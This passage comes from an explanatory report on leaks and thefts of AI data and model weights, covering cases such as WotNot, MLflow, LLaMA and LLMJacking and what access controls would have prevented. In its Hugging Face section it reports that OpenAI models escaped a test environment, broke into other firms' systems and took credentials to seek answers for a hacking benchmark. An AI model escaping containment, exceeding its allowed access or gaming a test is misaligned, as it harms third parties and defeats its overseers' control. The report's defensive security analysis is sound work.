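Searching for large files works well for finding model weights, but it would have worked poorly here because the images, videos and audio take up about 22.3 TB, while the chat logs and documents make up only about 2% of the volume.

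Two similar leaks have better-documented causes. WotNot, a chatbot company, left 346,381 files open in a Google Cloud bucket, including passports and medical records. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* quotes the company's explanation that it had changed the bucket's policies for "a specific use case" and had not properly checked who could then reach the files. Solvers like those described earlier could catch such a mistake before the change takes effect. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* adds that the bucket stayed open for more than two months after the first warning. An inventory with a named owner for each bucket might have shortened that delay, because the warning could have gone straight to that person.

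The other leak involved Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The storage required a login, but Firebase, the Google platform behind the app, makes it easy by default for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. A rule that admits every logged-in user is therefore much looser than a list of named accounts. For an app with millions of users, that list would contain the app's own server, which would decide which chats each user may see.

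### MLflow, where the model registry was the way in

An MLflow server tracks a team's models, their versions and the location of their files. It often runs on a cloud machine whose role may have permission to read those files. In August 2026, attackers began using a flaw in MLflow to steal such machines' credentials, as Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

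The flaw was in an MLflow function that sends a test message to a web address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the function required no login. MLflow checked the first address it received but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could redirect the server to its cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine collects temporary credentials for its role. Outsiders can't reach that service directly, but the server could, and it passed the reply back to the attacker.

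OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates the flaw's publication to 17 August. SecurityWeek quotes the security company WatchTowr, which saw attacks on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the flaw receiving its official number. Two days after publication, CISA urged federal agencies to install the corrected version, 3.15.0, within two weeks. An agency that met the deadline could still have been open to attack for most of those two weeks.

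Each victim was exposed until it updated the software or cut the server off from the internet. Temporary credentials gave limited protection, because an attacker could return for new ones while the flaw remained. The official record doesn't identify who discovered the flaw, and someone may have used it before August. WatchTowr warned about stolen credentials and secrets, but there is no public account of an attacker using them to take weights.

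Whether a named-account policy would have helped depends on which accounts were on the list. Suppose the developer in the running example had added its registry server to "weights-prod" as a fourth role. OnlyNamedRoles would then admit a thief with that role's credentials, but OnlyCompanyNetwork would still refuse the thief's requests from outside the network. Leaving the registry off the list would be safer, because it doesn't need permission to read the weights to record where they are. Some teams have MLflow deliver the files to users, so their server does need that permission, and a break-in is much more serious.

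The inventory software was itself the weak point, and an inventory of models would not have prevented the attack. A list of the developer's servers and their software versions would have been more useful, because it would have shown within minutes which machines needed the update. Developers still need a model registry, but they should protect it about as strictly as the buckets it describes.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

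Hugging Face runs a large public library of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used.

The agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from an isolated test environment. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym. The models targeted a Hugging Face dataset to look for information that would help them pass the test, not to make money or train a rival model.

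The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face discovered it with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Four days is short compared with nearly three years at Microsoft, but long enough to copy most models.

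Limiting access to a list of named accounts would probably not have kept the agent out, because it collected valid credentials along the way. Narrow permissions could still have limited what the agent could reach with each credential. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, though it didn't explain in its disclosure which control, if any, protected them.

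An inventory would have been more useful to Hugging Face after the break-in than before it. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data. A current record of which datasets each credential can open would shorten that kind of investigation and help the company decide which credentials to replace first.

The same models also broke into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said that in a small number of cases the models had used credentials that were already public. Earlier experiments showed that strangers pick up leaked keys within minutes, and AI agents can now find these keys too without being told to look for them.

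### LLaMA and weights that recipients pass on

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It shared the weights with researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 GB and fits on an ordinary external drive.

About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta got some copies removed from websites but could not recall the rest, so the leak has no end date. The post was public, so no investigation was needed to discover the leak.

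Meta had already limited access to approved recipients, but a list of named accounts can't control what people do with the weights after downloading them. Letting researchers run the model through an interface, without giving them the weights, would have prevented the leak. It would also have defeated much of the purpose of the release, because Meta wanted researchers to be able to study and modify the model.

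An inventory of recipients couldn't have prevented the leak either. It could have helped trace the source if each recipient's copy had carried its own hidden mark, like the one Brown and colleagues tested. The risk of being traced might discourage some people from leaking, particularly if the licence included penalties.

Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had released a compressed version of an older model. In both cases, people outside the developer held legitimate copies. Giving out fewer copies would have been the most effective control, and the inventory would mainly have helped by showing how many were already outside.

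### Intruders who want to run models

Many criminals break into cloud accounts for reasons other than stealing model weights. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes intrusions in which attackers used stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The report draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises how these attacks work. The intruders obtain a valid key, for example from a public GitHub repository, use it to enter the victim's cloud account, and start calling the provider's AI models. In several cases, the victim had never used those models, and the intruders switched the service on. One attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid controls, while watching the billing page to see how much the victim was paying.

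Victims' costs build up quickly. In one case, intruders made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google's figures for these costs, which were more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million before a victim cut off access. Some intruders use the models themselves, and others sell access. One reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a victim's bill for those models reached almost $1 million.

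Selling stolen cloud access is simpler than selling stolen weights. A thief with a copy of a large model still needs expensive processors to run it, and the copy loses value as newer models appear. Stolen cloud access includes the processors and the latest models, and the account holder pays for both.

Google's cases still don't show that weights are safe from intruders. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, where most companies use other people's models and have no valuable weights of their own to steal. So they are a poor guide to what an intruder would do inside a leading AI developer. The sample also favours attacks that run up a bill, because many victims find out from the bill, and copying a file from a bucket costs very little by comparison.

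The two kinds of theft can also start with the same key. Google reports that intruders search the account for more credentials and try to gain broader permissions. Intruders who found a serving-reader session could also read the weights, if they could send the request from inside the network. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal more credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

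A storage bucket policy doesn't stop a thief from running models. The developer needs a similar list for the model service, ideally an organisation-wide rule that allows only approved roles to call models or switch the service on. An inventory that includes AI services would shorten an attack, because an unlisted service would stand out. Google recommends treating every unauthorised activation as a critical security incident and setting spending caps to limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

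### The record on unreleased frontier weights

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading AI model's unreleased weights from cloud storage.

In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing and making images, announced that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its private image models then circulated online. The stolen weights were proprietary, but the models were modest adaptations of a free one, and a company of that size probably had far weaker security than a leading developer has today.

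There is much more evidence of people copying or using advanced models without taking the files. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Neither an inventory nor a bucket policy prevents this, because no one requests the weights from the storage service. A company that already had the weights would have less need for distillation, so the alleged attacks are weak evidence that the six companies did not have them.

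Another case in 2026 involved Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected companies. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, describes how a group guessed the model's online location. The group used information from a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and one member's access as a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models. The group was able to use the model, but the report doesn't describe any theft of weights. The case is relevant to access control because the contractor's legitimate permission allowed more access than anyone had intended.

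### The cases by failed control

Restricting access to named accounts would have been most effective against open storage. It would have limited the damage from stolen credentials but done nothing about copies already outside the storage system.

| Failed control | Case | Length of exposure | Effect of a named-account policy | Effect of a current inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on signed links | Microsoft | Nearly 3 years | Prevention, if access by key was also off | Earlier warning that private and public files were together |
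| Block on public access | 302.ai | Unknown | Prevention | Shorter exposure |
| Check after a policy change | WotNot | Over 2 months after the first warning | Prevention | Shorter exposure, with a clear owner to contact |
| Restriction on who can log in | Chat & Ask AI | Unknown | Prevention | Shorter exposure |
| Secure registry software | MLflow | Until each user updated | Less damage, if the registry couldn't read weights | Faster updates, if it listed servers and versions |
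| Protection of service credentials | Hugging Face | 4 days | Less damage | Faster investigation |
| Control over recipients' copies | LLaMA | Permanent | None | Help in tracing the source, if copies were marked |
| Protection of cloud keys | Stolen access to models | Hours or longer | Prevention, if it covered model services and the stolen key was not on the list | Faster discovery of unapproved services |

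The table can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is. It contains only incidents that somebody noticed and published, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others.

### Undetected thefts and prevented breaches

Outsiders discovered the leaks at Microsoft, 302.ai, WotNot and Chat & Ask AI. They could find them because the storage was open to the internet or the link to it was on a public page. Outsiders rarely discover data exposed only within a company, and the company has little reason to announce the exposure.

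An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that AI companies leave 100 sets of files exposed in a year, 20 to the whole internet and 80 only to their own staff. Outsiders find and report half of the public ones. One in 40 of the internal ones becomes known, perhaps after an employee steals something. The published cases would then be:

- public exposures: 20 × 1/2 = 10
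- internal exposures: 80 × 1/40 = 2

Ten of the 12 published cases (83%) would involve public storage, although public storage accounted for only 20% of the exposures. A developer that based its priorities on the news would put too much effort into blocking public access and too little into finding forgotten copies.

Theft is even harder to count than exposure, because the owner may never notice it and an intelligence agency has no reason to reveal a successful operation. The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights may therefore reflect good security at the leading developers, or thefts that nobody has detected or disclosed.

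Planted credentials can reveal some leaks that incident reports miss. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos, which sent about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Third parties visited the addresses and used the AWS credentials. Dragos attributed this to break-ins at providers, unauthorised reading of customers' prompts and poor data handling. A customer whose real key leaked in the same way would probably never learn where the thief got it.

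Successful controls leave even fewer public traces. When OnlyNamedRoles blocks a thief's request, the only evidence is a line in the developer's log. Collections of incidents therefore contain the failures of access control and almost none of its successes. They also miss the successes of inventories, since nobody writes about a forgotten checkpoint that a reviewer deleted before anyone could steal it.

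Developers could publish the number of requests that their weights buckets refused, but many of these would come from faulty programs and scanners guessing bucket names. A better measure would be the number of refused requests that carried a valid credential from a role not on the bucket's access list, but the developer would still have to investigate each one to tell a thief from an engineer who had used the wrong role.
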